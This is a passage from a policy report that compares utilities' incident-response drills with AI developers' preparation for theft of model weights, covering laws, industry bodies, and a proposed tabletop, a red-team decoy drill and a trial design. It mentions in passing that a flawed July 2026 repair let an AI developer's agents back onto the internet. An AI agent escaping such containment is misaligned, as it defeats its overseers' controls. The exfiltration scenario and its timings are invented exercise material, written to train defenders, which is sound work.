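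One utility merged its office and grid response teams after a hardware failure caused confusion over who was in charge, and its later exercises went more smoothly. Others planned for incidents lasting months, which could exhaust staff and drive some to resign. Even at these utilities, people had signed up for security courses and then missed them because nobody could cover their shifts, so recovering costs from customers doesn't guarantee time to train.

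Every utility that had used GridEx to exercise its plan said it was helpful, and many had changed their plans afterwards. These changes are better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because an auditor can check them. But FERC and NERC don't report how many utilities changed their plans or whether the new plans worked better, and the utilities may have answered more favorably because they were talking to their regulators.

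### What the law asks of AI developers

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to rehearse its response to an incident. The most specific US ones are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 in the form set by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Both require large developers to publish a framework covering, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents", but a developer could comply by describing a plan that its staff have never tried.

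The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, adds specific deadlines.

| Rule | Report of weight theft | Response plan | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008, for comparison | Not applicable, but one hour for a disruptive attack on important control systems | Required | At least every 15 months |
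| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury | Large developers must publish their approach | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Large developers must publish their approach in detail | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Within five days | Part of the developer's security measures | Not required, though red teams should test the defences |

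Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that an intruder has copied its newest model's weights, and there is no sign yet that anyone has used them. If it follows the EU code, it has until Saturday to send a first report. Under the California and New York laws, it wouldn't have to report the theft. Both laws also require a report within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. Read literally, that requirement wouldn't apply either, because weight theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has led to an injury.

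New York's original text was broader. The State Senate's 2025 version covered theft of weights, and unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity, and the amendments brought it into line with California's.

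The state laws require few reports of misuse either. Developers generally have to report misuse only if it caused catastrophic harm, which both states define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations almost certainly wouldn't have qualified. The EU code covers more misuse, and gives developers two days to report a model's involvement in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

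Even so, a deadline gives a developer something to practise for. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. DWT advises developers to have procedures for distinguishing such an incident from a technical bug in time. A tabletop exercise would show whether the engineers who find the first clue know that the 72 hours may have started.

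The state laws may also turn a promise to hold exercises into an enforceable duty. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the framework includes a yearly exercise, skipping it could count as a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend leaving the promise out, or wording it as vaguely as Anthropic did in 2025. A developer can also withdraw the promise later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

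New York could go further without a new law. The state's financial regulator will house a developer-funded office to oversee developers. The New York State Senate let this office consider additional reporting requirements, including information after critical incidents and the sharing of plans. The office could probably ask developers when they last exercised their plans, but it is less clear whether it could order them to run an exercise. Large developers must also give the office three points of contact, which is useful if those contacts can act in an emergency as well as answer a regulator's letters.

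The state rules may not cover some capable models. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, a dangerous model could fall below the states' threshold.

Federal law could replace the state rules before anyone finds out how well they work. A presidential order already directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. A House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models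 (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under a duty of care, a court might ask whether a careful company would have run drills, but that is much weaker than a requirement to test every 15 months.

As of late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass only a relatively weak measure on AI's electricity costs before the November elections. A developer planning its 2027 exercises should probably prepare for New York's deadline and be ready to change the plan.

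### The Frontier Model Forum and the resident assessors

Developers have built some substitutes for a regulator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum would be well suited to keeping an emergency contact list or planning a joint exercise.

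The forum's weakness is that its members decide what to tell it. Utilities also share much of their information with E-ISAC voluntarily, but a utility that hides a reportable attack on its control systems breaks a federal standard. A developer that hides a theft from the forum may break an agreement with its competitors, but they lack a regulator's power to investigate.

Outside assessors come closer to inspection. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently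 within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors like these could fill a gap that remains in GridEx, where players grade themselves. An assessor already working inside a developer could watch an exercise and return three months later to check whether staff had fixed the problems. This would be a new use of the arrangement, and it would need people who understand incident response as well as people who understand models.

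Bank examiners are only a partial comparison, because a bank can't send its examiners away and their regulator can order changes. METR and the others are there by agreement, so they can publish a criticism but can't make a company act on it.

Set beside a utility, a large American AI developer at the end of 2026 looks like this:

| Element | Utility | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to test the plan | Binding standard | Its own judgement, and any promise in its framework |
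| Place to share threats | E-ISAC, backed by a duty to report | Frontier Model Forum, for members |
| Outside checks | Auditors with legal authority | Assessors whom the company has invited |
| Money | Often recoverable through customers' bills | The company's own budget |
| Emergency orders | A specific power, which players have rehearsed | General powers, such as export controls |
| Extra specialists | Mutual assistance and contractors | Contractors, cloud companies and informal help |

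The government has already used one of those general powers, in the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Utilities can use exercises to find out which emergency orders they would be unable to carry out, but Anthropic found this out from a real order.

### Why rivals would keep quiet

Neighbouring utilities mostly serve different territories, so a utility doesn't gain customers when its neighbour is in trouble, and it may suffer a blackout as a result. FERC and NERC found that utilities told one another informally about suspicious activity because an early warning protected the whole sector. By contrast, an AI developer that discloses a theft could lose customers to the company it warns, and the details could show that competitor how it trains or stores its models.

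Competing developers still have some reasons to share information. The criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies was a shared problem, and a disaster at one developer could bring stricter rules for all of them. They would probably share an attacker's addresses and methods fairly readily. A developer would probably be less willing to tell the others that its staff took nine hours to find out who could stop a transfer.

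Lawyers have a separate reason to worry about written records of an exercise. Suppose an after-action report records that nobody on the night shift had the authority to cut off outgoing traffic. If the company doesn't fix this and a thief copies its weights at night a year later, the report would show a court or a regulator that the company had known about the problem.

AI developers already face that risk. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Nobody has reported that the subpoenas cover exercise records, but a lawyer would have to assume that a future one might. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give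 customers who were suing it a similar document, a security firm's report on its data breach.

Companies can try to protect the results of an exercise by running it through their lawyers and claiming legal privilege. The claim may fail, as Capital One's did, and restricting the report to preserve privilege can keep it from the engineers who have to fix the problems. The easiest protection is to write very little down, but that defeats much of the purpose of an after-action report.

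Utilities face a similar risk, which is reduced by promises about how regulators will use what they learn, such as the no-fault rule in GridEx and the anonymity that FERC and NERC offered the eight utilities. AI developers have less protection. California and New York exempt critical incident reports from public records requests, but the exemptions don't mention exercise findings. Both states can also share incident reports with other authorities, which under California's law include the federal government.

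One provision of the House draft, reported by GovTech, might help by extending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. That law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share technical information about cyber threats. It would give a developer more protection for sharing an attacker's methods than for admitting that its own staff responded slowly.

Staying silent is also risky. California's law protects employees who handle critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, so if an executive buries a serious finding, somebody else may report it. A company that has never held an exercise has no embarrassing report, but it would have to explain in court why it never checked.

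### The case against copying the regulator

The way NERC grades violations of its standard for less important systems suggests how a mandatory test can turn into paperwork. A utility that fails to test its plan within 36 months commits a violation of high severity. If it holds the test but fails to update the plan within 180 days, the violation falls in the lowest of four severity grades. An auditor can check the date of a test much more easily than the quality of a new plan, but this grading gives a busy utility more reason to hold the exercise than to act on what it learned.

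The reporting definition can have a similar effect. FERC and NERC found that some utilities started their response plans only for incidents that met NERC's definition of "reportable". Such incidents are rare, so those utilities had less cause to revise their plans. Utilities with one plan for the whole company used and reviewed it more often. An AI developer that reserved its plan for what California defines as critical safety incidents might almost never use it.

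The rule also probably isn't why the best utilities practise. Many of the eight tested their plans every 12 months when they could have waited 15. GridEx and Liberty Eclipse are voluntary, and they are far more demanding for players than a tabletop that satisfies the standard. The rule probably matters most to utilities that would otherwise do nothing. No study discussed here compares how utilities responded before and after the testing rule, so its effect on real incidents is unknown.

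AI developers could also organise drills more easily than utilities can. GridEx has to suit hundreds of organisations, whereas the security chiefs of the leading American AI developers could meet in one room. They could agree on a contact list in an afternoon and hold a first exercise within weeks. They wouldn't have to wait for a process like NERC's, in which standards go through drafting, industry votes and FERC approval, often over several years.

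Developers can usually change their systems faster as well. A utility may have to wait for a planned outage to replace a device in a substation, and then send a crew to each site. An AI developer can change who has access to its weights on the day an exercise exposes a problem. But this speed helps only if someone also checks the repair. OpenAI's quick repair in July 2026 missed a flaw that let its agents back onto the internet.

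These are good reasons not to copy the CIP standards wholesale, at least while developers are willing to practise, but they are less convincing for a developer that isn't. GridEx loses little when one utility stays away. If one of five leading AI developers refuses to join a drill, the others can't rehearse what happens when an attacker they have banned moves to that developer's model.

### What has to exist before a joint exercise

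For drills to work, the companies must first trust the organiser enough to reveal their mistakes. CISA seemed the obvious candidate after running two AI tabletop exercises, but it now has less to offer. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, quoted the head of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, who blamed "severe budget cuts" for the decision. Losing the assessments mainly hurts utilities and other infrastructure operators, especially small ones that can't afford to hire assessors. Large AI developers can pay for their own assessments, but they can't pay for a government agency to have enough staff to bring competitors together.

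The Frontier Model Forum could organise the exercise instead, with government officials as players. Developers outside the Forum would need invitations, and cloud companies would have to take part even if they don't build leading models. This arrangement is an inference from how GridEx works, and no source discussed here proposes it.

Participants would also need written protection for what they reveal. The organisers could let each company keep its own results, as GridEx does, and publish only lessons that don't identify anyone. But a contract between companies can't stop a subpoena. If Congress or the states want frank after-action reports, they will have to limit how regulators can use exercise findings, without letting a company hide a real incident by labelling it an exercise.

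The companies would also have to agree on when to report a theft. The two state laws don't help, because they require a report only after an injury. The EU code's five-day deadline is a better starting point, but a warning to other developers is most useful while the same intruder may still be inside their networks. Without an agreed trigger, players could spend most of the exercise debating whether to report the theft, as the European officials in RAND's exercises did over what counted as a national crisis.

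AI developers could put off several of the utilities' other arrangements. Large developers can pay for exercises without a guaranteed way to recover the cost. They also have little use for mutual assistance as utilities practice it, because few would let a competitor's engineers into the systems that hold their weights. Contractors could do most of the work those engineers would do. FERC and NERC found that many utilities keep contractors on retainer, and that utilities thought it important for contractors to learn their systems before an incident. Mutual aid between competitors would more likely mean sharing details about an attacker, or giving a victim access to a model, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face.

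A first exercise doesn't need a special emergency power either, because organisers can write an order under existing law into the scenario. But the government would need to decide which official would give the order, and that official should be one of the players.

A single AI developer can run drills with almost none of the support that utilities get from regulators and mutual aid. It doesn't need a regulator's permission to decide who may disconnect a cluster, and its board can demand a test as firmly as NERC does. Follow-up is its weak point, because the executives who would have to pay for a repair often decide whether it is urgent. An outside assessor could add some pressure by reviewing the list of unfinished repairs and publishing how old they are. The drill's controllers would have to play the rivals and officials whom the developer calls, and they may answer far more promptly than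 the real people would.

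## A drill for an AI developer, and how to test whether it helps

An AI developer can begin with a half-day tabletop exercise and a hands-on drill. The versions below are a new design that combines utilities' practices. Nobody has run them in this form, and the company, times and file sizes are invented.

Both exercises use the same theft. The weights of the company's newest model fill one terabyte. Intruders have compressed them to 100 gigabytes and begin sending them out at 00:57 on a Sunday, at 100 megabits per second, or 0.75 gigabytes a minute. The first alert appears at 02:10, and the copy will be complete at 03:10. Nobody tells the staff that they have an hour to stop it.

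### A half-day tabletop

Four hours is enough for a briefing, just under three hours of play, a short break and a 45-minute hot wash. CISA's first AI tabletop also lasted four hours. A much shorter session may disappoint the players. Vykopal and colleagues cite six ransomware tabletops of 20 to 70 minutes, which 90 decision-makers found valuable but too short.

The exercise has seven players: the head of the SOC, the infrastructure engineer on call for the cluster, a research lead, a lawyer, the head of communications, the executive who can order a shutdown, and an official from the agency the company would contact. A controller can play the official if necessary.

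| Minute | Scenario time | Inject | Player | Decision due | Information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sunday 02:10 | A page of 20 alerts, one showing 55 gigabytes sent from a weights server to an unfamiliar address | Security | Which alert to pursue, and whom to wake | The transfer is still running |
| 15 | 02:20 | The schedule shows a backup of that server tonight | Infrastructure | Accept this explanation or keep investigating | The backup goes to a different address |
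| 30 | 02:30 | Security asks to cut all outgoing traffic, which would interrupt customers and a training run | Executive | Cut all of it, cut part of it or wait | The training run saved its progress ten minutes ago |
| 50 | 02:50 | The transfer began from the account of a researcher who is on holiday | Research | Revoke her access now or try to reach her first | The intruders also have a second account |
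| 65 | 04:00 | Engineers want to wipe and restart the server | Infrastructure | Restart it at once or save its memory and logs first | Its memory holds the only list of files the intruders opened |
| 80 | 07:00 | Traffic records show how many gigabytes left | Research | Tell the executive that the thieves have all of the model, part of it or an unknown amount | The intruders compressed the weights |
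| 95 | 10:00 | The executive asks which authorities the company must tell | Legal | Which deadlines apply, and when each began | Nobody recorded when staff first believed this was a theft |
| 110 | 13:00 | A journalist asks whether the model has leaked and wants an answer within the hour | Communications | Confirm it, deny it or say that the company is investigating | The journalist has only an anonymous post |
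| 125 | Monday 09:00 | The company's first report reaches the agency | Government contact | Warn other developers now or wait for proof | Another developer has reported the same address |
| 145 | Thursday 16:00 | A software company says attackers used the developer's model to break into its network | Security, then the executive | Warn likely victims, restrict the hosted model or both | The attackers used a customer account, not the stolen copy |

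The facilitator keeps the last column private and reveals an item only when a player asks a person or checks a system that would have the answer. For instance, the executive learns that the company would lose little by stopping the training run only by asking the research lead to check. The first alert appears on a page with 19 others, so the players also have to do some of the detection themselves, although a real SOC would have a harder job.

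The players' decisions change what happens next. If the executive cuts all outgoing traffic at 02:30, the thieves have about 70 gigabytes. At 02:50 they have 85, and after 03:10 they have everything. The research lead then has to work out how much of the model was stolen, since 85 gigabytes could be 8.5% of the original file or 85% of a compressed one. The list of opened files would help, but the facilitator can release it only if the engineers saved the server's memory.

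*From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes software that handles this kind of branching. The software sends an inject at a set time, or when a team reaches or misses a milestone. A milestone is a true-or-false condition, such as "the team has answered the manager". Vykopal and colleagues found that exercise designers naturally think about how a story unfolds, but struggle to plan for a team not taking an expected action. For one team in one room, a facilitator can use a sheet of paper instead of the software.

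The correct answer to the lawyer's inject is that the EU code's five-day deadline applies if the company follows the code, and that the two state laws don't yet require a report. The company shouldn't wait to report until it knows exactly what the thieves took. Utilities' rules set a seven-day deadline for updates, so a first report can be incomplete (Folkerth, 2020, *Incident Response and Incident Management*).

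The final inject tempts players to blame the stolen copy of the model for the attack on the software company, but they should search their own customer logs first.

An exercise with ten injects is small. *PJM GridEx 2023 Lessons Learned* (Figuli and Sem, 2024) reports that the grid operator PJM used 70 in its part of GridEx VII, and that its simulation team made or received more than 600 phone calls. Participants in a tabletop would otherwise make no calls, so it should include two real ones. The head of the SOC should call the executive's night-time number, and the lawyer should call the agency's duty desk, which should know that an exercise is under way. Either call might fail, as some did in GridEx.

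Most of the other parts also come from utilities. The timed list of injects and the outside official come from GridEx, the executive's part comes from GridEx's executive tabletop, and the short list of ten comes from GridEx-in-a-Box. The argument over restarting the server comes from EPRI's tabletops. The hot wash and the tracking of fixes follow FEMA's doctrine.

A developer should replace any inject that doesn't fit its own weaknesses. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover what interested them instead of what trainees lacked, and they suggest starting from existing incident reports. OpenAI's account of July 2026 would be a good first choice.

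### Stopping a decoy theft by hand

In the hands-on drill, a red team tries to steal decoy weights from an isolated cluster, a setting modelled on Liberty Eclipse. The cluster runs real training jobs and answers simulated customer requests, so the defenders can't shut it down without disrupting that work.

The developer should first check its equipment without any players. NIST would call this a test, and gives the example of checking whether a chain of emergency phone calls finishes within a time limit. Here, an engineer would check that the control for blocking outgoing traffic works. Otherwise, a broken control would make a competent team look slow in the drill.

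The defenders have five tasks:

| Task | Finished when | What can look like success |
|---|---|---|
| Cut outgoing traffic | A harmless test file can't leave the cluster by any route | Staff have closed only the connection shown in the alert |
| Revoke credentials | Neither of the intruders' accounts can start a session or continue an old one | Staff have changed a password, but an open session still works |
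| Preserve logs | An evaluator can read the saved logs and memory on a separate system | Staff copied the logs after restarting the server |
| Report what left | Controllers have a written report to compare with their own records | The report gives the size of the file on the server, not the amount sent |
| Restore service | Jobs and customer requests run normally, and the test file still can't leave | Service is back, and so are the old access rights |

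The last task is there because OpenAI's repair in July 2026 was incomplete. Evaluators should try the test file again a day or two later.

Cluster engineers need their own role in the drill. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) describes a simulated energy network for training in which a "green team" plays the engineers of a solar plant. They watch the plant's output and try to tell routine fluctuations from an attack. Cluster engineers can do the same with outgoing data. For every decoy theft, controllers should start about three legitimate large transfers, such as a backup or a delivery to a research partner, and see which transfers the defenders cut off.

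Exercise control gives the red team its first account by white card and tells the defenders beforehand. Unlike players at Liberty Eclipse, the defenders can revoke credentials without submitting a request, because revoking them quickly is part of the task. Controllers then record the time and restore the red team's access.

Culler recommends giving the red team early access to the equipment and enough time to prepare, and reminding it that the exercise isn't a test of its skill. After each period of play, the two sides should compare notes, as they do at Liberty Eclipse. Controllers also need a code phrase that stops the drill at once if a real incident begins.

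The training network for solar plants runs on ordinary hardware, and text files define each scenario, so trainers can rebuild it exactly. An AI developer could copy most of its cluster the same way. But the copy will have less background activity than a real data centre, so the drill will show more about authority and procedures than about detection.

A developer could hold the tabletop once a year and the hands-on drill each quarter, with an extra drill whenever it moves its weights to a new system. NIST similarly recommends holding exercises at regular intervals and after organisational changes.

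### What to measure

Evaluators should define every measure before the first drill, or they may be tempted to choose whichever one improved.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to escalation | From the first alert on the SOC's screen until an analyst reaches someone with authority to cut outgoing traffic |
| Time to decision | From the same alert until that person gives an order |
| Time to containment | From the same alert until the transfer has stopped and the test file can't leave |
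| Wrong shutdowns | Legitimate transfers that the defenders cut, as a share of those that controllers started |
| Facts reported correctly | Score on ten facts that controllers know, such as when the transfer began and how much left |
| Fixes completed | Share of the agreed fixes that an outside checker finds working 90 days later |

Evaluators measure all three times from the same alert, so they can subtract one from another to find where the delay occurred. Suppose a team escalates after 20 minutes, gets a decision after 55 and contains the theft after 70. The team waited 35 minutes for a decision, while a faster way to block traffic could save at most part of the last 15 minutes. The developer would gain more by letting the night shift cut traffic without first asking permission.

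Evaluators should also record how long the transfer ran before the alert. This delay depends mainly on monitoring tools, so drills probably won't shorten it.

For each of the ten facts, a team should get one point for a correct answer, get none for "unknown" and lose one for a wrong answer. A team with six right, three unknown and one wrong would score 5, while a team that guessed and got seven right and three wrong would score 4. This seems fair because a confident mistake could send a government agency after the wrong problem.

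At the 90-day check, the outside checker should try each fix instead of accepting a closed ticket.

*A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* proposes similar measures for defenders: how quickly they detect an attack, how accurate their alerts are, how effectively they respond and how well they communicate with the engineers. It leaves testing its approach on teams to future work. The measures here are also untested, so a developer should expect to revise some after a trial run.

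### A trial that could show an effect

These measures describe how a team performed on one night. To find out whether practice improved the team, the developer has to test it before and after training and rule out other reasons it might be faster the second time.

People who repeat the same theft scenario could remember the answer. Švábenský and colleagues avoided this by giving one exercise to a new group of students in each of three years, 91 people in all. An AI developer can't replace its staff each year, so it needs two scenarios of about equal difficulty. Scenario A might involve a transfer from a storage server, and scenario B a transfer from a machine that serves customers. Organisers can try both on people who won't take part in the trial, then adjust the harder one. Švábenský's team held a dry run with colleagues and senior students before each session, though their aim was to find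 faults in the exercise.

A and B won't match perfectly, so half the teams, chosen at random, should start with A and the others with B. Suppose B takes every team ten minutes longer and training saves 15 minutes. Teams that go from A to B will appear to save only five minutes, and teams that go from B to A will appear to save 25. These average to 15 minutes, the true saving.

Random order doesn't control for other changes between the two sessions. The company might install better monitoring tools, or teams might improve just by taking the first test. The trial therefore needs a comparison group of teams that take both tests but train only afterwards. If trained teams improve by 25 minutes and comparison teams by 10, the best estimate of the training's effect is 15 minutes. The comparison teams still get the training, so managers have less reason to refuse the trial.

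The tests should start without warning, at any hour within an agreed period of several weeks, though lawyers, executives and a few controllers need to know the date. The second test should come at least a month after the training, because skills that fade by then are of little use against a thief.

Outside scorers should work from the logs without knowing which teams have trained. They should stick to simple facts, such as whether an account still worked at 02:41, because they will agree on those much more often than on anything that needs interpretation. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, three people rated how demanding the emails in a student exercise were. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is acceptable for research on learning, but too low for deciding whether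 a team "communicated well" in a trial with few teams.

Scorers need system logs as well as messages. In the student exercises, about a fifth of the milestone records included no email, mostly for simple steps such as blocking an address. A scorer who read only the messages would have missed those steps.

### How many teams the trial needs

Take the simplest case first, in which every team trains and the researchers compare each team's two times. Suppose the changes in time have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, meaning that a typical team's change differs from the average by roughly that much. With 12 teams, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the average gain by

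2.20 × 30 ÷ √12 ≈ 19 minutes.

The 2.20 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples. If the teams gained 15 minutes on average, the interval would run from a loss of four minutes to a gain of 34. The company could not rule out that training had no effect or slowed people down slightly.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 minutes, the trial needs about

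((1.96 + 0.84) × 30 ÷ 15)² ≈ 31 teams,

or 34 after a correction for small samples. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of finding one that does. With only 12 teams, the gain would have to be about 27 minutes to give the same chance.

Adding a comparison group would require many more teams, because the researchers would subtract one group's average change from the other's, and both averages are uncertain. Detecting the same 15-minute difference would take about 64 teams in each group, or 128 in all. If 12 teams were split into two groups of six, the interval would widen to about 39 minutes on either side.

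The researchers can manage with fewer teams if they use each team's first time to predict its second, instead of subtracting one from the other. If the two times have a correlation of 0.5, the total falls to just under 100.

All these figures depend on the assumed standard deviation of 30 minutes, which nobody has measured for AI developers. If it were 20 minutes, the simple before-and-after trial would need only 16 teams. A developer should therefore run a small pilot before deciding on the size of the trial. The pilot would also show how many teams never notice the theft. Those teams have no containment time, so leaving them out would make the results look better than they are. Researchers could instead compare the share of teams that stop the transfer before the copy is complete.

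### Shifts instead of companies

There aren't 34 frontier AI developers, let alone 128, so a trial could treat each on-call shift as a team. Five developers with six shifts each would provide 30 teams, close to the 34 needed for the simplest trial.

But shifts at one company share tools, managers and rules about who can cut traffic, so their results will tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of teams by

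1 + (shifts per company − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between companies. Nobody knows ρ for AI developers. In the student exercises, about a fifth of the variation in teams' success at milestones lay between teams. If companies differed to the same degree in how much their shifts gained from training, the divisor would be 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, and the 30 shifts would provide about as much information as 15 independent teams.

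Training some shifts at each company and making the others wait would remove much of this problem, because researchers could compare colleagues who work under the same rules. But the training could spread to the waiting shifts, since colleagues talk, swap shifts and cover for each other. More importantly, a drill might reveal that nobody on duty at night can reach the executive. Once the company fixes this, the untrained shifts become faster too, so comparing the shifts would not show the benefit of one of the drill's most useful results.

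The company should not delay the fix until the trial ends, because leaving a serious weakness open for the sake of cleaner data would be irresponsible. It should record the date of each fix and report the gains from fixes separately as well as it can. Researchers could instead assign whole companies to train or wait, which would capture the benefit of the fixes, but five companies are far too few for a reliable comparison.

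Pooling results over several years would provide more data, as would adding cloud companies and smaller AI developers. But each addition would also make the average less informative about any one frontier developer. A 15-minute gain at a cloud company with a large security operations center may be weak evidence of how much a drill would help a developer whose researchers can start large transfers without telling anyone.

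Without a comparison group, a developer can still test whether each shift can stop the decoy transfer within the copying window. This would show which shifts need help, but not whether training worked. Even if all 12 of 12 shifts stopped the transfer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

### Would developers share the results?

Developers can take part in a pooled trial without handing over a list of their weaknesses, which they would probably refuse to do. Each company can keep its after-action report private and give the researchers only the times, the scores and a code for each shift. Assessors already working inside the company could check these figures against the logs. The researchers would then publish the average gain across all the companies.

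Even an average containment time could help an attacker by showing roughly how long a theft can continue before somebody stops it. The developer can avoid this by publishing only the time saved. Readers would learn that practice cut containment by 15 minutes, but not whether staff now take 40 minutes or four hours. They could judge the training from this, but not the developer's security, so regulators might still want the actual times in confidence.

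Secrecy could also distort the result if companies withdrew after a bad drill. The researchers should publish their plan, including the main measure, before the first test and later report how many shifts dropped out. These precautions don't protect the records from a subpoena, so a cautious company may still refuse to take part. The companies that agree will probably be those most confident in their staff.

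### Would staff just learn to pass the drill?

Staff who know that the company measures containment time may start cutting off every large transfer. They would do very well in a drill that contained only thefts. The drill includes legitimate transfers to detect this behavior, and some drills should contain no theft at all.

Managers can also cheat, for example by scheduling their best analysts during the test period. Choosing shifts at random, without telling managers in advance, makes this harder. It is best not to offer rewards. The Department of Energy describes "winning" at Liberty Eclipse as leaving with a better understanding, and Culler warns against treating the exercise as a competition. A timed trial will feel more like a competition, but the developer can reduce the pressure by keeping training sessions unscored and no-fault, and by giving test results to the researchers without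 naming individuals.

Learning to pass a drill can be harmless, because an analyst who learns whom to phone at two in the morning can phone the same person during a real theft. But staff may learn to recognise only the kind of incident that organisers use most often. To check for this, organisers could test them on a third scenario that the trainers never see, such as a call from a customer who has found what looks like the company's model on a foreign server. If trained shifts did better than the others on large transfers but no better on the customer's call, the developer should vary its training before adding more of it.
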